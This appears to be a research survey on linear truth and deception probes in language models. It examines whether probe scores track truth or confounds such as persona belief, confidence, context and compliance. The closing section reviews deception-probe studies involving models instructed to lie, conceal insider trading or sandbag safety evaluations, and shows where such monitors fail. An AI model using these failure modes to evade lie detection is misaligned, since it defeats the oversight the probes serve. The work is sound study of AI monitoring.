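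Training a model on new "facts" can also change what a probe marks as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts by prompting or by fine-tuning on documents, and truth probes often marked those facts as true. When a system prompt told the model to scrutinise its beliefs, the effect weakened more for prompted facts than for trained ones. Implanting a false fact separates the model's belief from the truth label, but not necessarily from perceived consensus, because documents that present a claim as fact also suggest that people accept it.

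### Orthogonal directions can have correlated scores

Sturgeon and colleagues give another argument that truth and persona belief are distinct inside the model. They trained a second probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements, and it reached 95.2 percent accuracy. The cosine between its weights and those of the truth probe was −0.003, so the two directions are almost orthogonal.

Orthogonal weights do not imply uncorrelated scores, though. Take two activations that each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. One probe has the weights (1, 0), so its score is the first activation, and another has (0, 1), so its score is the second. The cosine between the weights is zero, but the scores correlate at 0.8. In general, for probes with weights u and v and activations with covariance matrix Σ,

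correlation of scores = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

The cosine leaves out Σ, so it equals this correlation only if the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which is far from true of real activations.

Ying and colleagues call the same formula "Mahalanobis cosine similarity." The ordinary cosine explained 56 percent of the variance in how well their probes transferred from one kind of statement to another, and the version with Σ explained 98 percent. Their probes for definitions and for empirical facts had nearly orthogonal weights, yet a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

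The cosine of −0.003 therefore can't show that truth scores don't depend on persona belief. The average scores from Sturgeon and colleagues' truth probe are more informative. They were −1.10 for era-believed statements and −0.97 for era-false ones, compared with +0.41 for truths accepted at the time. Persona belief therefore made little difference to the average score among the false statements. The second probe's accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a language model wrote the two kinds of statement from different instructions and may have left cues in the wording.

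### The user's belief

A user's opinion can change a model's answers. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* found that models accepted myths most often when the prompt expressed sincere belief in them and least often when it was very sceptical. Ying and colleagues come closest to testing the separate question of whether truth probes follow the user's opinion.

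As the previous section described, their probes transferred well among five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) but had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. One was sycophancy. To collect examples, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. The model switched to the expert's answer in 8.5 percent of cases. They paired each switch with an honest answer to the same question:

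| Case | Model's answer when asked alone | User's preferred answer | Model's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A | A | A |
| Sycophantic | A | D | D |

The pairs separate the final answer from model belief but not from the user's belief, because the final answer matches the user's preference in both rows. A probe that followed only the user's belief would give both answers the same score and have an AUROC of 0.5, as would a probe that responded to neither belief. The observed 0.55 shows that the probes barely followed model belief here, but not what they followed instead. A regression on these data can't estimate the effect of the user's agreement, because that agreement never varies.

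Adding cases in which the model kept its answer despite the user's disagreement would help show whose belief the probe follows. A probe that followed the user's belief would score those answers low, and one that followed the model's would score them high.

The problem may come partly from the training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Probes for factual and other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70B model, before that training, and 0.62 in the chat version.

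Ying and colleagues' other difficult data set varied what the user expected. The prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, followed by true and false statements. The researchers counted the false statements as honest, because they complied with the request, and the true ones as lies. Truth and compliance are therefore always opposed, so an AUROC of 0.55 for compliance means 0.45 for truth. The probes followed neither property clearly, or followed both about equally.

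This result is hard to convert into shares of variance explained by truth and by expectation. Under the previous section's conversion, if the same probe had an AUROC of 0.95 for truth where truth and expectation agree, truth would explain about 17 percent of the variance in pooled scores and expectation about 23 percent. If that AUROC were 0.99, the shares would be 26 and 32 percent. Both calculations assume that noise is equal under very different prompts, which seems unlikely.

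Ying and colleagues take the success of the probe trained on all the data sets together as evidence that the activations contain domain-general truth directions. But to succeed on the inverted data, this probe had to score false statements higher than true ones, while doing the reverse on the other data, so it can't have been following the truth label alone. Something like "this is what the context calls for" fits its behaviour better, and is similar to the prescribed answer in the secret-bit game.

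The researchers used erasure to look for both general and specific directions. When they applied iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to all the data sets together, the first direction had an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00 on each. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that worked on one data set and were near chance on the rest. They also used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time. Probes for the remaining kinds still worked on their own data, but transferred to only some of the other kinds.

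Several directions evidently predict the labels, and a probe's training data affects which mixture of them it learns. Erasing a direction does not identify the concept behind it. A direction that works on only one data set may encode a special kind of truth or a quirk of how a language model wrote the statements. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their generated data may contain spurious features.

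They also tested whether the directions influence answers. On 1,024 factual questions, they shifted Llama 3.1 8B's activations along each direction and measured the difference in log probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one data set increased this difference by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05. The general direction reduced it by 0.07, multiplying the odds by about 0.93. Both effects are weak, and the second favors wrong answers. The researchers suggest the general direction may have this effect because it mixes factual knowledge with sycophancy.

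A user can also influence a probe's score during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on a model's first answer and, without refitting it, tracked its score after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score moved with the answer the model kept. This suggests that the probe tracked the model's commitment to an answer, as in Yang and Jia's retraction experiment, and that the user's opinion affected the score mainly by changing that commitment.

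### Truth scores depend on context

Prompts about personas and users also change the text before a statement, which can affect a probe even when no one's belief is involved. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They placed a premise before a hypothesis. For example, the premise that December is in winter in New York came before the hypothesis that New York's days are shortest in December. The premise could be affirmed, denied, irrelevant or scrambled into random characters.

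A probe could measure three kinds of belief. A prior belief doesn't depend on the premise. A conditional belief is based on treating the premise as true because the text asserts it. A marginal belief depends on the model's own judgement of the premise, whatever the text asserts.

The probes did not measure prior beliefs. In one Llama 2 model, a probe trained on hypotheses alone gave them an average probability of 0.50. Adding an affirmed premise raised the average to 0.75 for hypotheses it supported and lowered it to 0.25 for those it contradicted. Every layer where probes were accurate was also sensitive to context. This probe's errors were closer to the pattern of a conditional belief, so an assertion in the text counted partly as evidence, whoever made it.

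Irrelevant text also changed the scores. An unrelated premise changed the same probe's score for an individual hypothesis 85 percent as much as the relevant premise did, and a scrambled premise changed it 89 percent as much. Training on examples with premises reduced these figures to 56 and 43 percent. The neutral facts in the role-play study may have produced part of its gap in a similar way.

One data set separates truth scores from general opinion unusually well. It describes pictures that the model can't see, in sentences such as "The children are wet", and the public has no opinion about the children in one particular picture. An affirmed premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" still raised the scores of hypotheses it supported and lowered those of hypotheses it contradicted. A probe trained with premises gave the supported hypotheses an average probability of 0.88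 and the contradicted ones 0.11. A stored estimate of what people believe can't account for that difference.

Schouten and colleagues also moved the premise's activations toward "false" along the truth direction. The probability of the hypotheses it supported then fell by up to about ten percentage points, so the direction is causally involved in how the model combines statements.

These results don't show how much truth alone contributes to the scores, because the researchers report average probabilities and ratios of changes, and measured neither consensus nor likelihood. The pictures rule out general opinion as the whole explanation of the context effect, but likelihood could still contribute, since a supported hypothesis is also a more likely continuation of the text. Schouten and colleagues conclude that the scores are not coherent enough to be called the model's beliefs.

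## Do truth probes add anything to the model's confidence?

Several of the experiments on personas and context left open whether truth probes track how likely or certain a claim is rather than whether it is true. The usual test compares a probe with a number the model already outputs, and the result depends heavily on which number researchers choose.

### Text probability and confidence are different controls

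Marks and Tegmark controlled for likelihood by including sets of negated statements, in which truth and text probability are negatively correlated. For example, a language model will usually assign a higher probability to the false statement "Paris is not in France" than to the true statement "Paris is not in Japan", because "France" is a more likely word than "Japan" in a sentence about Paris. A probe that tracked text probability would therefore rank many of these statements in the wrong order.

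They also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely one. These probes beat chance on ordinary statements about cities, where true statements are more probable, but did poorly on negated statements. Probes trained on true and false statements generally did better, so they must detect something besides how probable the text is.

This control rules out text probability as an explanation, but not confidence. When asked whether "Paris is not in France" is true, a model would normally answer "no" with near certainty. Its signed confidence follows truth on both negated and affirmative statements, so a probe that tracked only signed confidence would pass the test.

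Researchers made a more direct comparison in 2023, putting questions to models and also training probes on their activations. The probes were slightly more accurate. But the two mostly disagreed where one of them was uncertain, and much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration in those cases, not from a larger number of confident, correct answers. (A calibrated classifier is right about 70 percent of the time when it gives a probability of 70 percent.)

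Better calibration doesn't require extra information. Suppose a model is biased toward "yes", giving it a probability of 0.8 for true statements and 0.6 for false ones. With a cut-off at 0.5 the model accepts all of them, but with a cut-off at 0.7 it makes no mistakes. A probe trained on truth labels learns this correction automatically. In some cases, though, probes and answers succeeded on different inputs and did better in combination, which suggests that each contained information the other lacked.

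### A partition with stated confidence as the outcome

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* calculates how much of the variation in a model's stated confidence is explained by its activations but not by token probabilities. The researchers showed Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, 3,000 trivia questions with its own earlier answers. For each answer, they asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and recorded the midpoint of the chosen class, such as 0.85 for the class from 0.8 to 0.9.

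One set of predictors was six summaries of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The other was the activations at the line break just after the answer, before the model has processed the request for a rating. All R-squared values come from held-out data.

| Predictor of stated confidence | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Lowest token log-probability | 0.101 |
| Mean token log-probability | 0.084 |
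| First token's log-probability | 0.070 |
| Variance of the log-probabilities | 0.051 |
| Last token's log-probability | 0.039 |
| Highest token log-probability | 0.025 |
| All six summaries | 0.100 |
| Unique to activations at layer 40, beyond all six | 0.38 |

The 0.38 figure is probably too low. The researchers used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and fixed the strength of the penalty in advance. With over 5,000 activations per token and only 2,400 training examples in each fold, a poorly chosen penalty can cause severe overfitting. When they tuned the penalty in another analysis in the same paper, the activations alone explained about 0.75 of the variance. Since the six summaries explain only 0.10, at least 0.65 would then be unique to the activations.

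The researchers also recorded negative unique shares as zero. Suppose log-probabilities explain 0.10 at some layer, and adding thousands of uninformative activations lowers the held-out total to 0.04. The difference is −0.06, but the published value would be 0. This rule cannot affect a share of 0.38, but it hides how much overfitting lowers the total at weak positions, and it biases small shares upward. For example, if the true share is zero and its estimates vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, replacing the negative estimates with zero gives an average of 0.008.

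The comparison slightly favours the activations because they come from the run in which the model gave its rating, while the log-probabilities come from an earlier run. According to the reliability estimate above, only about 63 percent of the variance in a rating is stable between the two runs. Correcting for this would raise the log-probabilities' 0.10 to about 0.16, which is still small.

Stated confidence is evidently not just a readout of token probabilities. When the researchers replaced the activations at the line break with those from a low-confidence question, the model's stated confidence fell, which supports this view. But the experiment can't show that activations contain information about truth beyond confidence, because the variance that only the activations explain is variance in confidence.

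Token probabilities might explain more of the variance if the partition used correctness as its outcome instead of stated confidence. In the same experiments, mean log-probability predicted whether Gemma's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. About 77 percent of the answers were correct, so the earlier conversion for unbalanced classes gives R-squared values of roughly 0.14 and 0.10. Mean log-probability therefore explains more of the variance in correctness than in stated confidence.

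### Four confidence signals in one conversation

Controlling for one measure of confidence may leave the others free to influence a probe's score. *Not One Belief* measured four signals on the same conversations, in which a user replied to the model's first answer by asking again, agreeing or proposing another answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the signals behaved differently:

| Signal | Change after the user's reply |
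|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy was flat or rising |
| Likelihood of the answer's tokens | Often rose on the same turns |
| Probability that the model's own answer is true, according to the model | Barely moved, except when the user proposed a wrong answer |
| Probe trained on first answers | Rose when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the correct one |

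When the user proposed a wrong answer, the model's probability that its own answer was true fell by 0.26 on average, and by 0.85 where the model abandoned a correct answer for the wrong one. By contrast, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated an error after the user asked again.

If a regression controlled only for the model's judgement of its own answer, the rise in the probe's score would appear as variance that confidence doesn't explain. That variance would have nothing to do with truth, since the answers were still wrong. The probe's pattern held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and had some support in Llama-3-8B, but not in the four other models, so it isn't a general finding about probes. The experiment is better evidence that no single confidence measure can replace the others.

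### Predicting a correct answer or judging a given statement

Most comparisons between probes and confidence concern answers that the model wrote, whereas a truth probe in the original sense judges a statement that someone else supplies. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other. Servedio et al. (2025) argue that earlier evidence came from unrealistic synthetic statements, which limits how far it applies to text that a model generates itself.

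Testing a probe on a model's own answers differs from testing it on given statements in two ways. A model normally favours the answer it gives, so a probe can predict correctness from certainty alone. Questions also vary in difficulty, so a probe that recognises hard questions can predict errors without assessing the answers. Recognising hard questions would not help on a set of given statements that has one true and one false statement for each question.

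Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, tested a probe on supplied answers to multiple-choice questions. Using 50 labelled questions, they subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from those for correct ones, then scored new answers along the resulting direction. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this score outperformed the log-probability of the answer's text by up to 32 percentage points on two factual benchmarks and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA.

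The log-probability of an answer's text is a weak measure of confidence, though, because it also depends on the answer's wording and length. Armstrong and colleagues used it as their main comparison throughout, so these margins don't show that the direction would beat a stronger measure, such as the probabilities a model gives to lettered options.

The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, but they are poor evidence for hidden knowledge because the wording of that benchmark's answers partly reveals which are true. A direction fitted to labelled TruthfulQA answers could pick up those cues, while the model's ordinary output is not fitted to those labels.

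### What question difficulty does

A probe that detects only whether a question is easy can still separate correct from incorrect answers better than chance. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of easy questions and 50 percent of hard ones correctly, and that there are equal numbers of each. Among all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the probe ranks 53.6 percent correctly, because the correct answer comes from an easy question and the incorrect one from a hard question. It ranks 6.0 percent backwards and ties on the rest, which gives an AUROC of 0.74.

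Difficulty would also explain 19 percent of the variance in correctness. If the confidence measure did not capture difficulty at all, the probe would appear to have a large AUROC gain and a unique contribution of 0.19. Both would fall to zero once the researcher added difficulty to the baseline, and the probe's AUROC for distinguishing between two answers to the same question would be 0.5.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a similar drop in real data. Kirin used a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters, which ran the same layers four times for each token. The model answered logic questions whose conclusion could be true, false or unknown. Kirin read the activations over only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and kept only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. Reading everything up to the final-answer line would have been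 misleading, because 56 percent of usable answers in one set stated the correct conclusion before that line.

On the first set of questions, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. The log-probabilities of the same 48 tokens reached 0.515. Kirin reports a gain of 0.243, but this is just the difference between the two separate scores. The combined classifier compressed all its inputs together, which left the two log-probability features almost no weight among 24,576 activations.

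Kirin corrected this and collected 1,164 new questions with longer proofs. The new baseline also included six facts about each question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof.

| Predictors, second set of questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities only | 0.530 |
| Log-probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Activations only | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The gain fell to 0.053, with a 95 percent interval from −0.006 to 0.109. This baseline is stricter than any practical one because one of the six facts was which option is correct, and nobody would know that for a new question. The log-probabilities barely test the model's confidence, because they measure how sure it was of its first 48 tokens, before it had given an answer.

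Comparing answers to the same question removes difficulty as a factor. Kirin's probe scored the correct answer higher in 74 percent of 73 such pairs (interval 64 to 83 percent), against 52 percent for the baseline, so it detected more than difficulty. Much of what it detected may be visible in the text, however, because a small language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the prompt and the same 48 tokens, without the activations, got 72 percent. In a later check on 237 pairs, the probe succeeded in 76 percent of cases where the wrong answer came earlier than the correct one and 52 percent of the others, which suggests it may have been detecting haste. On grade-school mathematics, it succeeded in 53 percent of pairs, and the interval included chance.

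Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, read activations before the model had produced any token. A probe at that point can only judge whether the model is likely to get the question right, since there is no answer yet to assess. Kazei compared the probe with four classifiers that used the question's text or features such as its topic. For Qwen3-1.7B, on a new set of 784 questions, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier, and it was 2.5 points less accurate on the questions about obscure facts. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe outperformed the best classifier by 24.9 and 21.3 points on two existing benchmarks, and most of that advantage remained after Kazei removed refusals.

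None of Kazei's baselines included the model's confidence, so the Llama result shows only that Llama's activations contain more information than these classifiers could extract from the question. The extra information could well be confidence. Kazei suggests that the models differ because Llama's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently but wrongly. In Qwen, token probability was a weak indicator of whether an answer was correct. The mean log-probability was about −0.10 for correct answers and −0.15 for the rest, and the two distributions overlapped heavily.

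*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with confidence on attempts at the same programming problem, so neither could score well just by detecting which problems were harder. The paper mainly studied diffusion models, which write code by repeatedly filling in and revising a partly masked text, and counted an attempt as correct if it passed its tests. For the diffusion model DiffuCoder, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842. Token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, had 0.838, and another confidence score had 0.798. For the conventional model Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe had 0.677 and the log-probability of the code had 0.703.

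The difference of 0.004 for DiffuCoder is negligible. It comes from 95 attempts at 19 problems, and Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer using the scores they reported, which favours the probe. Even a true difference of zero would not mean that the probe had failed to detect correctness, because a probe that works will look redundant if correctness affects it through confidence, as in the mediation example.

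### How stronger baselines change the gain

Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built the most thorough baseline in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They trained a classifier on each of five kinds of information: which answer the model gave, its surface form, its text, the prompt, and a group of confidence signals that included token probabilities and agreement between samples. They trained another classifier to combine the five scores. They then added the activations as a sixth score and left everything else unchanged.

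Two models performed two computer security tasks. The first was to recall the identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if it contained an identifier that does not exist. The second was a multiple-choice test.

| Model and task | Five outputs combined | Activations alone | All six | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
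| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The activations improved all four predictions, and the 95 percent interval for each improvement lay above zero. But the probes with the highest AUROCs on their own added the least. On the identifier task, the identifier itself predicted the label almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, which left little room for improvement.

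The gain from activations also depended on how completely the baseline covered the model's output. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, and its gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when Li and colleagues added the full response to a baseline that had included only the chosen option. Removing the group of confidence signals from the baseline increased the gain, although the final predictions became worse. As with a noisy consensus column, some of the probe's apparent gain can come from information that the control fails to measure.

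### Why a gain in AUROC is not a unique share

AUROC is compressed near 1, so equal gains can represent very different amounts of information. The squared distance between the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, d², avoids some of this. Under the normality assumptions used earlier,

d² = 2 × [Φ⁻¹(AUROC)]²

and a signal whose errors are independent of the baseline's simply adds its own d². Applying this to the smallest and largest gains that Li and colleagues found, and assuming that half the answers are correct, gives:

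| | Qwen, identifiers | Llama, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in AUROC | 0.0016 | 0.0596 |
| d² without activations | 10.46 | 0.88 |
| d² with activations | 11.00 | 1.49 |
| Gain in d² | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Gain in explained variance in correctness | 0.010 | 0.091 |

One AUROC gain is 37 times the other, but the gains in d² are nearly the same. In each case, the activations add about as much as an independent signal with an AUROC of 0.70 or 0.71 would. The comparison is rough because scores near the ceiling are rarely normally distributed, but it shows that a gain of 0.0016 doesn't necessarily mean the activations contain almost nothing new.

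Two signals can have similar AUROCs whether or not either adds information to the other. Suppose a probe and a confidence measure both have an AUROC of 0.84, roughly as in the DiffuCoder results. Combining them changes nothing if they are identical, but raises the AUROC to 0.92 if their errors are independent. Miglani and colleagues compared the signals separately and did not report a combined score, so their data are compatible with either possibility.

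The unique share of truth in the probe's score differs from all of these figures because it treats the score as the outcome. The gain in explained variance still sets an upper limit on it, through the partial correlation described earlier. For Llama's multiple-choice answers, the baseline explains about 0.180 of the variance in correctness under the same assumptions, so the squared partial correlation is 0.091 / (1 − 0.180) = 0.11. The unique share is this value multiplied by the fraction of the score's variance that the baseline leaves unexplained, so it can't exceed 11 percent. For Qwen's identifiers, the limit is about 4 percent. Some of the unique share could still be question difficulty, because the baseline measured difficulty only through the wording of the prompt and the model's own outputs.

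## What deception-probe studies can and cannot show

In experiments, models usually lie because of something in the prompt, such as an instruction, a role or an incentive. A deception probe can detect that cue instead of the lie, so it has even more rival concepts than a truth probe. When judging a published result, it helps to check whether the researchers measured the rival concepts, whether those concepts varied independently of the label, whether the researchers put them into one regression with the label, and how reliable the labels were.

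### Probes trained on paired instructions

The best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain how the main version works in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. A system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's reply after each prompt, and train a logistic regression to predict which of the two prompts was used. The probe uses the activations at every token of the reply except the last five, so in a statement about the largest mammal, it uses those for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that makes the statement true or false.

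Both prompts come with the same statement, so neither its truth nor its popularity can predict the label, which is an advantage over ordinary truth probes. But the researchers supplied the reply, so the model doesn't lie in either case, and the label records only whether the prompt asked for deception.

The probe still did well on its first tests, with AUROCs above 0.96 on scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Its reported detection rate is less reliable. At a cut-off meant to flag 1 percent of ordinary responses, the probe reportedly caught 96 percent of deceptive ones in role-playing scenarios. Cooney could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the cut-off using the scores of single tokens instead of each response's average score. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2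 percent. The error did not affect the AUROCs.

Later tests were less favourable. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, found that the probes often flagged text that resembles deception but has no deceptive purpose, such as sarcasm, the sincere errors of a medieval peasant, and translations of someone else's lie. Natarajan and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than chance, with Gemma 2 9B on one part of the MASK benchmark. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes of this type distinguished the two instructions even on replies that stated no answer, where there was nothing to lie about.

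### Fifteen personas that contradict the facts

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, by Maximilian von Klinski and colleagues, is the most direct test of what such probes track. The researchers had each of three models adopt 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five exist in the real world (such as a flat-earther), five are fictional (such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*) and five are historical (such as a medieval physician). Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as the default assistant and once as a persona. The researchers kept only questions on which the assistant was right and the persona clearly wrong.

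They count a persona's false answer as a lie, even though it is in character, because it contradicts what the model says by default. Their reason is practical, since a user receives the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a persona.

In these data, every true answer follows the assistant system prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers added a control, the shared-persona prefill, which inserts both the true and false answers after the same persona prompt. The false answer is the one the persona would give, so truth now conflicts with other properties of the answers.

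Three further tests oppose truth to one rival at a time:

- **Likelihood:** The prompt contains a game that rewards wrong answers. After many rounds of wrong answers, another wrong answer is far more likely than a correct one.
- **Persona belief:** The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance:** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct sum appears in round brackets and a wrong sum in square ones.

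The researchers tested eight earlier probes, a chat-format version of one of them, and a new probe of their own. All AUROCs below measure how well a probe ranks true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe and what it was trained on | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe (facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
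| Marks/Bürger Truth (true and false statements) | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie (the same in chat format) | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE (paired instructions) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay (characters with a reason to lie or be honest) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Zou RepE (paired instructions) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
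| Cooney (replies to "Did you lie?") | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy DolusChat (true and false answers to one prompt) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| MacDiarmid (yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?") | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description (yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?") | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

With a shared persona prompt, the paired-instruction probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and Cooney's from 0.901 to 0.328. Both probes tended to rank the persona's falsehood above the truth.

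In the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes ranked most wrong sums in the requested brackets above correct sums in the wrong brackets. The exception, the self-description probe, appears to have its sign reversed. Flipping the sign would give 0.804 on the personas' own prompts and 0.044 on compliance. Truth and compliance are always opposed in this test, so it shows only which had more influence on a probe's scores. Likelihood probably doesn't explain at least two of the failures, because Cooney's probe and the Marks/Bürger Lie probe scored 1.000 when likelihood was opposed to truth.

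### A rough partition of the persona results

Von Klinski and colleagues did not report a joint model, but one of their appendices gives AUROCs for both answers after the default assistant prompt, which allows a rough partition between truth and a rival variable, R. R is +1 for the answer that fits the character in the prompt and −1 for the other. Truth and R agree after the assistant prompt, because the true answer fits the character, and are opposed after a persona prompt, because the false answer fits.

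These are the aligned and opposed sets that the earlier conversion from two AUROCs to two shares requires. For Cooney's probe, the AUROCs are 0.991 and 0.328, so

2(a + b) = 1.414 × 2.366 = 3.345

2(a − b) = 1.414 × (−0.445) = −0.630

This gives a weight of 0.679 for truth and 0.994 for fit. The total variance is 0.461 + 0.988 + 1 = 2.449, of which truth explains 19 percent and fit 40 percent. The same calculation for other probes gives:

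| Probe | AUROC, assistant prompt | AUROC, persona prompt | Share of truth | Share of fit with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | 0.978 | 0.976 | 67% | 0% |
| Cundy DolusChat | 0.986 | 0.901 | 58% | 4% |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | 0.976 | 0.885 | 54% | 3% |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | 0.893 | 0.819 | 36% | 1% |
| Cooney | 0.991 | 0.328 | 19% | 40% |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.819 | 0.438 | 6% | 12% |
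| MacDiarmid | 0.881 | 0.325 | 5% | 24% |

The shares are approximate because they depend on the conversion's assumptions about noise, use AUROCs averaged over 15 personas, and leave out any overall shift in scores between the prompts. Fit also combines likelihood, compliance and persona belief, which these data can't separate.

The Cundy probe had the lowest compliance score of all, 0.032, but the table shows that fit with the prompt explains little of its variance on the personas. So a probe that favors correctly formatted sums doesn't necessarily favor falsehoods that suit a character.

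The share attributed to truth may also be too high, because two other properties always accompany truth in the persona data. The assistant wrote every true answer and a persona wrote every false one, so a probe that detected the persona's voice would seem to track truth after either prompt. The true answers are also presumably the popular ones, since most people believe that the Earth is round and that the Moon landing happened. The tests with sums remove the difference in voice by using the same wording for both answers, but almost everyone also agrees that 7 × 6 is 42, so none of these data separate truth from perceived consensus.

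### Training on examples that conflict

The new probe's advantage comes mainly from its training data. Like the Marks/Bürger Lie probe, it was trained on true and false statements inserted after a request to state a fact. In these examples, a true statement is both compliant and likely. The researchers added questions, such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, with an instruction to always answer "No". They inserted both "Yes" and "No" as answers and labelled the factually correct one honest. The models assigned more than 99 percent of the probability to the obedient, wrong answer.

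The combined training set therefore contains examples in which truth agrees with compliance and likelihood, and others in which it conflicts with them. Adding the conflicting examples raised the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.976 with a shared persona and from 0.105 to 1.000 on compliance. A version without the element-symbol questions did equally well, so the extra subject did not cause the improvement. An earlier change, reading the activations at the token that ends the reply instead of the last token of the statement, had raised the Marks/Bürger Truth probe from 0.607 to 0.898 with a shared persona.

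The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are weak evidence because, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, the probe had trained on similar conflicts. The 0.976 is better evidence, since role-play is very different from an order to answer "No". But truth still conflicts only with likelihood and compliance in the persona data, so this result can't show how the probe would handle a kind of conflict missing from its training. The probe was weakest on fictional personas: for the British wizard, its AUROC with a shared persona was 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3 27B.

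On Gemma 4 31B, Cooney's probe scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the tests for likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but only 0.171 with a shared persona. The researchers conclude that the three tests probably miss other confounders. One candidate is a stronger form of persona belief. Describing Nora's private opinion may leave the model's own outlook unchanged, whereas a model playing a conspiracy theorist may treat the true statement as the lie when asked "Did you lie?"

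### What the 70.6 percent explains

Natarajan and colleagues report that the choice of system prompt explains 70.6 percent of the variance in performance across probes. Each row in their data is a probe rather than a statement, so this figure is different from a share in a commonality analysis of statements.

One study trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instruction pair, factual training set, tokens and layer. In an analysis of variance, the instruction pair explained 70.6 percent of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7 percent, the training set 2.5 percent and the choice of tokens 0.6 percent, leaving 23.6 percent unexplained. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0 percent.

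Suppose one prompt produces probes with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.78 at two layers, and another produces 0.60 and 0.62. The prompt explains 99 percent of the variance in these four numbers. That percentage would be the same whether the probes' scores tracked lies, popular opinion or the tone of the instructions, so it doesn't show what a probe measures. It also depends on how widely the prompts and layers vary. The researchers wrote 57 new instruction pairs but tried only three layers in this comparison, and a wider range of layers might have explained more of the variance.

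Natarajan and colleagues argue that prompts matter most because the probes capture an intention to deceive, while the training facts supply only content. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because changing the prompt also changes its wording and the model's task. The compliance explanation better fits one of their examples, in which the model is told to protect Boeing's reputation and the standard probe flags a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

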